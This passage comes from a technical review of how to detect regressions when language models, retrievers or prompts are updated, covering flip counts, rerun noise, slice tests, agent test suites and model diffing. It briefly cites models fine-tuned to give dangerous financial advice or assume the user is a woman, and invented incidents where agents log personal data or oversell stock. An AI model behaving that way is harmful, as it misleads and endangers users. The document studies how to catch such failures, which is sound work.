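The Llama update has lower trust compatibility than the worked example (71% against 97.9%) but higher error compatibility (about 87% against 60%). Both differences come largely from the difficulty of the test. Llama 3 got only about a third of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions right, so most of its successor's failures were bound to be on questions that Llama 3 had also failed. Yan and colleagues' relative rate corrects for this, and it is 42% in both cases. Both compatibility scores are hard to interpret without the error rates.

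Some right answers on hard tests are also lucky guesses. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 61 of 147 right answers became wrong after the Qwen2.5 update. If both versions had guessed independently, three quarters of the old version's right answers would, on average, have become wrong without any loss of knowledge.

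Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict which right answers an update would break. They scored each warning signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen new failure as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH. Adding a measure of how far the two versions' token probabilities diverged raised the MATH scores by about 0.06 to 0.09 for three of the five updates, and by almost nothing for the other two. Divergence helped more often on programming tasks than on multiple-choice questions or simple arithmetic, but not for every update. No signal was best in every case, and combining several seldom beat the best single one.

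Sheng and Lu offer a hypothesis to explain this. A multiple-choice answer rests on a single choice, so the model's confidence in that choice captures most of the relevant information. They suggest that a model can write a whole program fluently and confidently, yet the program can still fail because of one line. New failures also weren't simply the questions that were hardest for the old model. The old model's low confidence predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it scored between 0.44 and 0.64.

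Calculating these scores requires knowing which answers the old version got right, and nobody knows that in live use. Low confidence is also common on questions that both versions get wrong. When Sheng and Lu scored the signals on all the questions, the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from between 0.82 and 0.85 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu also tested using the signals to send the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, divergence caught five of the 17 new failures and accuracy rose by 1.8 points, while confidence caught none. For a Llama update on another programming test, divergence caught eight of 26 new failures, but there was no net gain because the old model failed other questions sent back to it that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer should expect weaker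 results. The signals may be more useful for deciding which outputs a person should read.

### Replaced retrievers

Some updates replace only the retrieval component. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, started with BM25, a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. They replaced it with three neural retrievers, called BGE, E5 and SPLADE, on three collections of questions. A retriever succeeded if at least one passage that human judges had marked as relevant appeared near the top of its results. These are the figures for BGE when the top ten passages count:

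| Collection | BM25 successes | BGE successes | Repaired | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general) | 1,600 | 2,777 | 1,274 | 97 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 6,484 | 7,088 | 747 | 143 |
| FiQA (finance) | 306 | 462 | 184 | 28 |

Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions than BM25 did, at every cut-off the researchers tried, but each also failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded. When only the first passage counted, these losses ranged from 8.6% to 37.5% of BM25's successes. As a control, Irankhah and Arif made small changes to BM25's own settings. With ten passages, those changes lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, while the neural retrievers lost 63 to 97. So most of the neural retrievers' losses there go beyond what such small changes would cause.

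The BGE retriever lost more old successes than E5 on Natural Questions, but E5 lost more on the finance questions when 20 or 50 passages counted. A company that chose between them using general questions could pick the worse one for its finance customers. Merging BM25's ranking with the new retriever's reduced the losses but often reduced repairs too. For BGE on Natural Questions, one way of merging cut the new failures from 97 to 23 and the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873.

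The share of successes lost also depends on how success is defined. A HotpotQA question often needs more than one passage. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to appear in the top ten, BGE lost 13.7% of BM25's successes instead of 2.2%.

They then gave the retrieved passages to a small language model and checked its answers. BGE had lost the relevant passage for 143 HotpotQA questions, and 24 of those answers went from right to wrong. For most of the others, the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. The researchers also sampled 143 questions where both retrievers had found a relevant passage, and nine of those answers went from right to wrong. At that rate, the full set of 6,341 such questions would give about 400 newly wrong answers, though the sample is small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 210 to 730. For E5, the same calculation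 gives about 80 newly wrong answers, compared with 33 where it had lost the passage. Most new answer failures therefore seem to occur on questions where the retrieval test showed no problem, so a developer who replaces one component should compare the final answers too.

### Rewritten prompts

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts for two smaller OpenAI models in up to three rounds, then compared the first and final prompts on questions GPT-5 had not seen. One task was to decide whether courtroom statements were hearsay. The original prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini gave little more than that instruction, and GPT-5 replaced it with a step-by-step procedure. Accuracy on the questions used to choose the prompt rose from 76% to 96%. On the 49 unseen questions, the model went from 35 correct answers to 36, because the new prompt fixed seven failures and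 introduced six. On the same task, GPT-4o-mini gave one fewer correct answer overall, but 17 of its 49 outcomes changed.

In five of the nine combinations of model and task, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change. But on a task that involved removing personal details from requests, the two numbers were equal for GPT-4.1 Mini, which newly passed ten questions and newly failed none.

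Comparing only the first and last prompts can hide large swings in between. On 25 hearsay questions, the first rewrite of GPT-4o-mini's prompt introduced seven errors and corrected one. The second rewrite corrected seven errors and introduced none. If the developer had released each prompt as soon as it was written, users would have experienced both changes.

Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether it helps to tell GPT-5 which questions its last edit had repaired or broken. In five runs with this information, 3.1 out of 25 outcomes changed per round, compared with 5.2 in five runs without it. Accuracy on unseen questions still fell by more than five points in both sets of runs.

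### Answer keys and chance

Paired counts are exact for the cases tested and the answers recorded, but the grading can be wrong. Irankhah and Arif note that the human judgments in their collections may be incomplete. If a new retriever finds a good passage that no judge reviewed, the result can be counted as a failure. Such errors are especially likely when an update produces different but equally good outputs, because the people who wrote the answer key may never have seen outputs like the new ones.

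Most answer keys also allow only right and wrong, so the counts don't separate refusals from fabrications. The counts can show who is affected only if the test records something about the people behind the requests, which public benchmarks rarely do. Srivastava and colleagues could trace the comedy failures because the word "comedy" appeared in the reviews.

The counts also cover only cases in the test set. The developers of the character recogniser would have needed zeros in their test set to find that the update had ruined its recognition of them. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that a benchmark may contain cases users rarely meet, and a new failure on those may do little harm.

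When each version runs only once per case, chance can produce apparent new failures and hide real declines. If the old version gets a case right with probability *p* and the new version with probability *q*, the comparison records a new failure with probability *p* × (1 − *q*). If both versions get a case right 90% of the time, that probability is 9%, so a test of 1,000 such cases would show about 90 new failures and 90 repairs even if the update changed nothing. If the update lowered the success rate on a case from 90% to 60%, one run of each version would show a new failure only 36% of the time.

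Mitra and Mahmud acknowledge that some of their flips may be of this kind, since outcomes also changed when they reran an unedited prompt. Sheng and Lu removed the random choice of words, which makes an answer easier to reproduce but doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips in excess of those caused by restarting the system, changing the software that runs the model or grouping the requests differently.

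## Separating real change from run-to-run variation

If a case's result changes between one run before an update and one run after it, the change may be due to chance, because a model has only some probability of getting a case right. To find out whether the update changed that probability, a developer has to run the case repeatedly on each version and estimate it for both.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, but this was usually the larger of the two when Wang compared pairs of models. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a paired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 8 points to reach significance with one run each, but only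 2 to 4 points with many runs. Prediction noise is the main obstacle to studying the composition of failures, because that requires knowing what happened to particular cases.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem. A patient's score on a depression questionnaire varies from one sitting to the next, so a better score after therapy may not mean that the patient is better. In 1991 Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index (RCI), which divides the change by the amount of measurement error to expect. *suddengains*, a paper on software for analysing therapy data, sets out the steps:

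standard error of a score = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

RCI = (score after − score before) / standard error of the difference

Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A change counts as reliable if the reliable change index (RCI) is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which should happen to only 5% of patients who have not changed.

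In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to test questions instead of patients. The study covers two updates, Llama 3 to 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 (7 and 8 billion). Each model answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, with some randomness, and a question's score was the share of its ten answers that were right. Cacioli estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two halves and correlating them. For Llama, the standard errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so the standard error of the difference was 0.085 and the threshold for reliable change was 0.167. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so a question's score had to change by at least two answers in ten to count as reliable change. The same was true for Qwen, where the threshold was 0.107.

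| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| All reliable changes | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

The small gains in accuracy were thus the net result of much larger gains and losses. Both updates brought more gains than losses in psychology and economics, but the new Llama was less accurate than the old one in physics, and the new Qwen was less accurate than the old one in law.

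Cacioli also checked how well single runs detect these changes, using Llama answers with the randomness switched off. Single runs showed no flip on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. They flagged 329 changes, of which 83 (25%) were not reliable by the index. Those 83 are about 5% of the unchanged questions, although the abstract gives the figure as 25%.

### How many of the changes are real

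The study's weakest point is its error term. Cacioli uses the same value for every question in a pair of models, an average dominated by questions whose answers hardly vary because a model nearly always gets them right or nearly always gets them wrong. For a question that both versions answer correctly half the time, ten samples per version give the difference a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.22, which is larger than the 0.167 threshold. Such a question has about a 50% chance of showing a "reliable" change when nothing has changed, ten times the intended rate.

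Cacioli acknowledges the problem and replies that even more questions showed reliable change when the error was calculated separately for questions of different difficulty. But separate errors would lower the threshold for very easy and very hard questions, which are the majority, so the total could rise even if many of the flags on questions of medium difficulty were false.

Cacioli also compared the counts with chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. But the shuffle seems to test only the direction of change. It moved labels in blocks, and swapping all ten answers to a question turns an improvement into a deterioration without altering how many questions changed. Choosing the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changed questions at random would also give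 a 95th percentile of about 299. Improvements and deteriorations could not both exceed that figure, so the result is little evidence of whether the deteriorations were noise.

The Llama counts are also inconsistent. Cacioli gives 426 changed questions in some places (the 21.3% in the table) and 591 in others. The 591 consist of 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, both above the shuffled 95th percentile of 229. But 229 is about the 95th percentile that coin tosses would give for 426 questions, and the 426 consist of 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below 229.

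The size of the changes is better evidence that many of them are real. At least 213 of the 426 Llama questions, or half, shifted by 0.5 or more. Chance would produce a shift that large on at most about 4% of unchanged questions, or roughly 40 of the 952 that Cacioli analysed in detail. Half of Qwen's 560 questions shifted by at least 0.9, which chance almost never produces. The finding of large movements in both directions therefore looks sound, although the exact percentages are doubtful.

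Those 952 questions remained after Cacioli excluded the ones that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which were 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen. Excluding them raises Qwen's share of reliable changes from 28% to 86%, but 28% describes the update better because nothing visibly changed on the excluded questions. Ten samples can still miss a modest decline on those questions, since a model with a 74% chance of answering correctly has about a 5% chance of getting ten right answers in a row.

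Sorting the questions by their old score creates a misleading pattern. Among questions that Llama 3 got right at least eight times in ten, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Among those it got right at most twice, 163 improved and none deteriorated. This is partly because a perfect score can only fall and a zero can only rise. Regression to the mean also contributes, because the high-scoring group includes questions on which the model was lucky the first time, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next ten samples. Cacioli accepts this, but argues that regression can't explain the losses by subject, because it would have affected the same subjects in both model families. That is reasonable, although the association between subject and direction of change was weak (0.12 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer can avoid the problem by sorting cases by their scores in one batch of old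 runs and measuring the change from a second batch of old runs.

Cacioli recommends at least three samples per question, since three give a reliability of 0.90. That figure is high mainly because the questions differ so much in difficulty. Three samples can separate easy questions from hard ones, but for a question that both versions get right half the time, the standard error of the difference in their measured accuracy would be 0.41 with three samples from each version.

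### Agents that work in many steps

Repeated runs matter even more for agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. In one example, random word choice was switched off, and two runs of the same agent were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, inserted its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

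Across ten identical runs, an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 34% of the problems on average. In five attempts, it would solve 53% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of the problems it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Even for the overall score, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports similar instability in agents that use websites, with 12.1 to 14.3% of tasks changing outcome when an unchanged agent ran again.

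*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a test procedure for such agents. The developer runs each scenario many times and calculates a confidence interval for its success rate. The scenario passes if the whole interval is above a required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, a scenario that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs is inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. At the same 90% success rate, the scenario would need about 200 runs to pass.

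To compare two versions, the procedure reports a regression if the drop in the success rate is statistically significant and also reaches a minimum size chosen by the developer. If the drop is not significant, the new version passes only if there were enough runs to detect a drop that mattered. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, Bhardwaj's formula is:

runs per version = 8.57 × [old rate × (1 − old rate) + new rate × (1 − new rate)] / drop²

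For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives 8.57 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 215 runs of each version, roughly twice the number Bhardwaj states. Requiring a minimum observed drop also weakens the test. If the developer sets the minimum at 10 points and the true drop is also 10 points, the observed drop will fall short about half the time, however many runs there are. The minimum should therefore be well below the drop the developer wants to catch.

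Hundreds of runs per scenario are expensive, so Bhardwaj adds the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, which updates the evidence after each run and stops once that evidence is strong enough. In experiments with four models and three kinds of task, it stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100. Bhardwaj also condensed each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers describing, for example, which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what it cost. Comparing fingerprints flagged a change in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing success rates never did.

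These results are weak evidence that the procedure catches regressions. Bhardwaj did not plant any, and every agent succeeded on every run, so there was no drop in success to detect. Without a known change, we also can't tell whether a fingerprint alarm was correct. Bhardwaj reports a 100% saving from analysing recorded runs, but those include no runs of a new version, so they can't show what an update changed. The fingerprint is still promising for studying the composition of failures, because an agent may start using different tools well before its success rate changes.

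### Measuring the excess over a baseline

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) used reruns to judge changes to the software that runs a model. A small version of Qwen3 answered 3,380 benchmark questions with random word choice switched off. Restarting the unchanged system altered 1.38% of outcomes, and reordering the questions altered 1.72%. Seven speed features that should not affect the answers each altered between 1.47% and 1.78%, about as many as reordering did. Storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision altered 3.36%, 1.65 points above the reordering baseline. Compared with one of the original runs, this change corrected 63 wrong answers and introduced 61 new errors, so accuracy barely changed.

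A single pair of reruns is a poor baseline. The three pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions, and when Rane used the quietest pair as the baseline, an unchanged system failed the test. Rane recommends at least three reruns, some with the requests reordered. Software that processes each request identically, whatever else the computer is handling, can remove this noise. With that software, reruns matched exactly, and the 8-bit memory still altered 3.91% of outcomes. The software slowed the unmodified system by about 4%. This method works only if random word choice is off and the developer controls the software.

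Otherwise, the developer should rerun the new version as well as the old one. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the reason while studying whether a medical agent's decisions depend on the patient's background. For any case with two possible outcomes:

expected flip rate between versions = average of the two versions' own rerun flip rates + (change in success probability)²

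If the success rate on a case falls from 90% to 60%, two runs of the old version disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the new version disagree 48% of the time. The average is 33%, and the change in success rate adds 9 percentage points, so the flip rate between versions is 42%. If the success rate instead rises from 60% to 90%, the flip rate between versions is still 42%, which is below the 48% rate at which two runs of the old version disagree. A developer who had rerun only the old version would see no more flips than expected from run-to-run variation.

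Small shifts are hard to detect because the change is squared. An average excess of one percentage point could mean that 1% of cases flipped completely or that every case shifted by 10 points.

Together, these findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Run each version at least three times on the same cases, under conditions close to live use.
2. For each version, calculate how often two of its runs disagree on a case, averaged over all pairs of runs. The average of the two versions' figures is the baseline.
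3. Calculate how often an old run disagrees with a new run, again over all pairs, and subtract the baseline. Resampling the cases gives a confidence interval for this excess.
4. Repeat the calculation for each type of failure and each group of people that matters, because baselines differ. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main test, reruns disagreed 2.2% of the time on whether to escalate a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% of the time on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs.
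5. Rerun the cases that seem to have changed, and judge them only on the fresh runs, so that luck in the first batch doesn't count. By Bhardwaj's formula, confirming a fall from 90% to 60% on a single case takes about 32 runs of each version, so this step is practical only for a short list.

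## Regression test suites built around behaviours and kinds of case

Confirming a change on a single case can take dozens of runs, so developers need a way to watch many cases at once. In ordinary software they use regression tests. Each test is a stored input with an expected output, and developers rerun the whole suite of tests after every change. A test that passed before must still pass. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that will catch it if it returns. One failed test is enough to stop a release, because the same code given the same input should produce the same output.

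Language models break these assumptions. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the correct behaviour is often a range of acceptable answers, and that a test can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. Answers can also be partly right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Almost every update also makes the system fail some cases it used to pass, so a developer who stopped a release for each one would rarely release anything.

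### Slices instead of single cases

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argue in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that developers should test slices, which are subsets of cases that share a feature. A slice test fails when the score on the slice changes by more than a set amount. A single new failure may not trigger it, but when the test does fail, developers can see what kind of case has got worse, which they can't see from a fall in overall accuracy.

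In a study of toxicity detection, researchers asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts and treated each of the ten pairs of older and newer models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Even when accuracy improved, at least one prediction went from right to wrong 87.9% of the time. Run-to-run variation doesn't seem to explain most of the new failures, since 63.8% were on cases where a model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

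On GitHub, 90% of the new failures were toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set, so the updates mostly caused missed toxicity rather than false alarms. Severe cases made up 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the new failures among them. Discussions with toxic remarks about code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions and 33.3% of the new failures among them, although that slice had only about 16 discussions.

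One update lowered accuracy on the GitHub data by an average of 16.8 percentage points and raised it on the online comments by 11.8. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method was the cause. If the new model had become more reluctant to call anything toxic, that single change could explain both results, because it would raise accuracy on the comments, only 4% of which were toxic, and lower it on GitHub. They did not test this explanation, but scoring toxic and non-toxic cases separately would show such a change on either data set.

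A slice test also has to include the prompt. Another update lowered accuracy on the comments by 9.6 points with a plain instruction, but raised it by 4.1 points when the prompt also contained two labelled examples.

### One threshold or many

In the worked example of 10,000 requests, whether the update passes depends on the threshold. It passes if overall accuracy must stay at 95% or above, but fails if accuracy must not drop by more than two points in either group, because accuracy in the smaller group drops from 95% to 90%.

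Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives an invented example of an agent that approves product reviews. A developer edits the prompt so that the agent sends fewer angry reviews to a human. The pass rate on 200 test cases rises from 91% to 95.5% (Song gives 93.5%, but the parts add up to 95.5%), but the agent now approves reviews containing personal data in three of the 20 privacy cases. A threshold on the overall pass rate would accept this edit, while a separate threshold for privacy would stop it.

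*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) reports two revisions to the software around a video model. One changed the results of 11 out of 506 tests, and the other changed 214. A rule that accuracy must not fall would have accepted both revisions.

Using many thresholds, like running many separate significance tests, makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a suite has 20 slices of 50 cases each, and the system has a 95% chance of getting each case right. If the developer requires at least 90% accuracy on every slice, a given slice has about a 4% chance of failing by bad luck, and there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 20 will. A single 90% threshold on all 1,000 cases together would almost never raise a false alarm. But if accuracy on one slice really fell from 95% to 80%, overall accuracy would drop only to about 94%, and the overall threshold would almost certainly miss the change. The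 slice threshold would catch it 95% of the time. With 200 cases per slice, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 2%, so most of the false alarms are due to the small size of the slices.

Thresholds can also reflect severity. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest requiring a programming assistant to pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format all structured data correctly and commit no security violations. They admit that they set the thresholds in their own small trial by intuition. Song requires a system to pass every safety case in each of three to five runs. Even this strict rule can miss uncommon failures. A system that leaks personal data in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 20 cases, run five times each, without a leak.

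Some developers instead limit how far each score may fall. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release rule that allows a drop of at most five points on the test suite of each earlier release and two points on a general suite. If a developer measures drops only against the previous version, losses can accumulate. Five updates that each lower a slice's score by four points would all pass a five-point limit, but together they would lower it by 20 points.

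### Forming and ranking slices with CASPER

Ma and colleagues could slice the GitHub discussions because other researchers had already labelled the causes and targets of the toxicity. Most test sets have no such labels. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, form slices from the way an agent works instead. They tested the method on an agent that fixes bugs in Python software, using 500 problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The method has five steps:

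1. Run the old version on every problem and calculate ten measures of its behaviour from the logs. These include the share of steps it spent on testing, how often those tests failed and whether it edited the same files as the human programmer who originally fixed the bug.
2. Divide the problems into slices of five to 19. A search algorithm starts with random divisions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. It favours slices in which the agent behaved similarly and either solved nearly all the problems or failed nearly all of them.
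3. After an update, run the new version on one to four problems from each slice.
4. Classify each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged, using the change in the failure rate on those problems and the share of the slice they represent. The classifier learns from other updates whose effects are known.
5. Rank the regressed slices first, then the improved ones, then the unchanged ones. Within each class, put the slices with the largest changes in behaviour first, as measured by a model that predicts success from the ten measures.

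To find out which slices had really got worse, Muse and colleagues compared full results for the old and new versions:

| Update | Problems solved | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Prompt: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
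| Prompt: new format for commands | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The last update raised the success rate by almost 25 points, yet a fifth of the slices got worse. That fraction may overstate the problem, because Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse if it has even one more failure than before. Regression to the mean probably contributes too, because many slices contain only problems the old version solved, and the comparison has no rerun of the old version as a baseline.

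Muse and colleagues scored the ranking by how quickly a developer working down the list would find the slices that had got worse. The ranking beat a random order by 7.7% to 49.5%, depending on the update and the number of problems run. The smallest gains are doubtful because a random order should average about 0.5 on this score, but the reported random scores are only 0.40 to 0.45. On the two model updates, CASPER scored 0.48 and 0.47 with one problem per slice. It scored 0.60 to 0.61 with four, but that means running 208 of the 500 problems, which loses much of the reduction in testing.

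The slices also have no obvious names, because they group problems by how the agent worked and whether it succeeded rather than by subject. A developer still has to read the problems in a regressed slice to find out what they have in common.

### Changing inputs in known ways

Metamorphic testing creates test cases by changing an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. For example, adding extra spaces to a film review should not change whether a classifier calls it positive, while adding "not" in the right place should reverse the answer. Testers can use these rules, called metamorphic relations, to generate thousands of tests from existing cases without labelling the altered versions.

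*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) applies ten of these relations to successive versions of a text classifier. Four test sentiment classification, for example by inserting a negation. Three test whether the classifier can judge if one sentence follows from another, and two of these swap gendered words. The other three apply to any text and add spaces, change capital letters or introduce typing errors. For each relation, the tool compares how often the two versions respond correctly to the altered inputs, using only cases where both got the original right. An ordinary paired comparison on the original inputs would count all of these cases as unchanged.

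The researchers tested four versions of a classifier based on BERT, an older language model. They started with a base version, retrained it, trained a smaller model to imitate the larger one (distillation), and then reduced the smaller model's numerical precision. Across these three updates and several data sets, they made 81 comparisons and found 16 regressions, 11 of which were serious enough under the tool's rules to block a release.

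In one update, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But across 7,513 cases, the share of answers that stayed the same when researchers added spaces fell from 69% to 45%. Distillation caused the most regressions and lower numerical precision caused only one, though a single example of each kind of update is not enough to generalise from.

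All 16 regressions involved spaces, capital letters or typing errors, and none involved negation or gender. These results suggest that updates can make a classifier less reliable on untidy text even when its accuracy on clean text holds steady or improves. How much that matters depends on how often real users write this way, which metamorphic testing can't measure.

### Turning incidents into permanent tests

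Many suites are built from past failures. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. It also distinguishes capability tests, which an agent often fails at first, from regression tests, which it should pass almost every time. A capability test can become part of the regression suite once an agent passes it reliably. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a suite that combines core tasks with past failures and runs after any change to the model, prompt, retrieval ranking or main document collection. The suite checks for broken rules, such as a leak of private data, rather than for changes in wording.

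A course page from Anthropic shows how such a test works. An insurer's instructions to a coding agent include a line forbidding it to log full responses, which may contain personal data. A developer deletes the line, thinking that other safeguards make it redundant. The agent then writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number. An existing privacy check misses this because it looks only at fields marked as personal, but a stored test for this situation fails and blocks the change.

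Incidents involving agents are harder to turn into tests because an agent may not take the same steps twice. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this by recording the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. In one example, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the agent reads the figure as 1,000 shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The developer adds a limit on the size of trades. To test the limit, the software replays the model's recorded request for 1,000 shares and checks that the new trading code blocks the sale.

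Chawla and Koul's benchmark has only six incidents, which they built themselves with simulated models. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired code, and the tests detected 51 of them, including every one that let the original unsafe action through. Of the 141 the tests missed, 110 were impossible to detect with these recordings, mostly because a single recorded input can't exercise every part of the code.

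This kind of replay suits changes to the surrounding software better than changes to the model. A test that reuses the old model's request shows whether the new code would block that request, but not whether a new model would make it. Running the new model live would show this, but the model may call tools in a different order from the recording. Song therefore looks up each recorded tool response by the details of the call instead of its position in the sequence. If the new model makes a call that the old one never made, there is still no recorded response to replay.

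### Why suites miss new kinds of failure

A useful regression suite needs plenty of cases that already work, because a suite made only of past failures can give a misleadingly positive result. Suppose the developer in the worked example builds a suite from the 500 requests that the old version got wrong. The new version gets 200 of them right, so the suite shows a large improvement. But it misses all 200 new failures, because it leaves out the requests that the old version handled correctly.

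A regression suite also needs cases that test for opposite errors. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude assistant, it included questions that needed a search and questions that the model should answer from what it already knew. With only the first kind, an update that made the model search for everything would have looked like an improvement. Similarly, if a suite checks for wrongful refusals but not for fabricated answers, an update that replaced wrongful refusals with fabricated answers would look like an improvement.

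Adding cases helps only with failures that someone has seen or imagined. Chishti and colleagues wrote their 25 test prompts around the failures they expected, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees such a set covers what matters. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for when a test suite for agents is thorough enough. Developers of ordinary software can measure what share of the code their tests run, but that measure is little help in predicting how a model will respond to a request nobody has tried.

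Suites also become less informative with age, because improved models consistently pass more of the old tests, which then no longer help distinguish better versions from worse ones. Song recommends keeping any test that has caught a failure unless a review finds it obsolete, and never removing one just to get a release through. This protects against the return of old failures, but a long record of passes is weak evidence that an update has introduced no new kinds of failure. To find new kinds, developers have to examine the outputs without deciding in advance what to look for.

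## Searching outputs for failure types that no test covers

Model diffing means comparing two models to discover differences that nobody specified in advance. A person could do this by reading pairs of answers from the old and new versions, but many changes are too slight to notice one pair at a time. Researchers therefore use language models to read the answers, or compare the two versions' internal computations. Both approaches produce a list of candidate differences, and someone still has to work out which are failures.

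### Comparing answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that needs only the two versions' answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It builds on an earlier system called *VibeCheck* (2024) and works as follows:

1. Run both versions on the same 1,000 prompts, drawn from a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat.
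2. For each prompt, have a language model list the differences between the two answers, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. Remove the model names and group the descriptions by meaning. Without the names, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same group.
4. Have a language model summarise each group as one testable hypothesis about the version that most of its descriptions pointed to. Drop the group if that version accounts for less than 65% of them.
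5. Give a judge, also a language model, the hypothesis and a pair of answers in random order. Without knowing which version the hypothesis names, the judge decides which answer shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does.

The judge first checks each hypothesis against the original 1,000 prompts, then against 500 new ones to guard against coincidences. The new prompts yield two measures:

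frequency = cases where the judge picks either answer / all cases

accuracy = cases where the judge picks the version named in the hypothesis / cases where it picks either answer

If a behaviour is equally common in both versions, accuracy is about 50%. Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases, always in the new version, scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every case but points to the new version only 55% of the time also scores 0.1. Kempf and colleagues report the two measures separately because the first behaviour could be a serious new failure, while the second is only a slight tendency.

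They also have three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting it is and on how well it avoids being too specific or too vague. A claim that one version uses a certain punctuation mark more often is too specific to be much use, and a claim that its answers are "better" is too vague for a developer to act on.

### Three experiments

Kempf and colleagues first tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a small data set) to behave in a known way. One was a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and the other was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third experiment compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a later preview. These are some of the hypotheses about the changed versions:

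| Changed version | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | States false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% |
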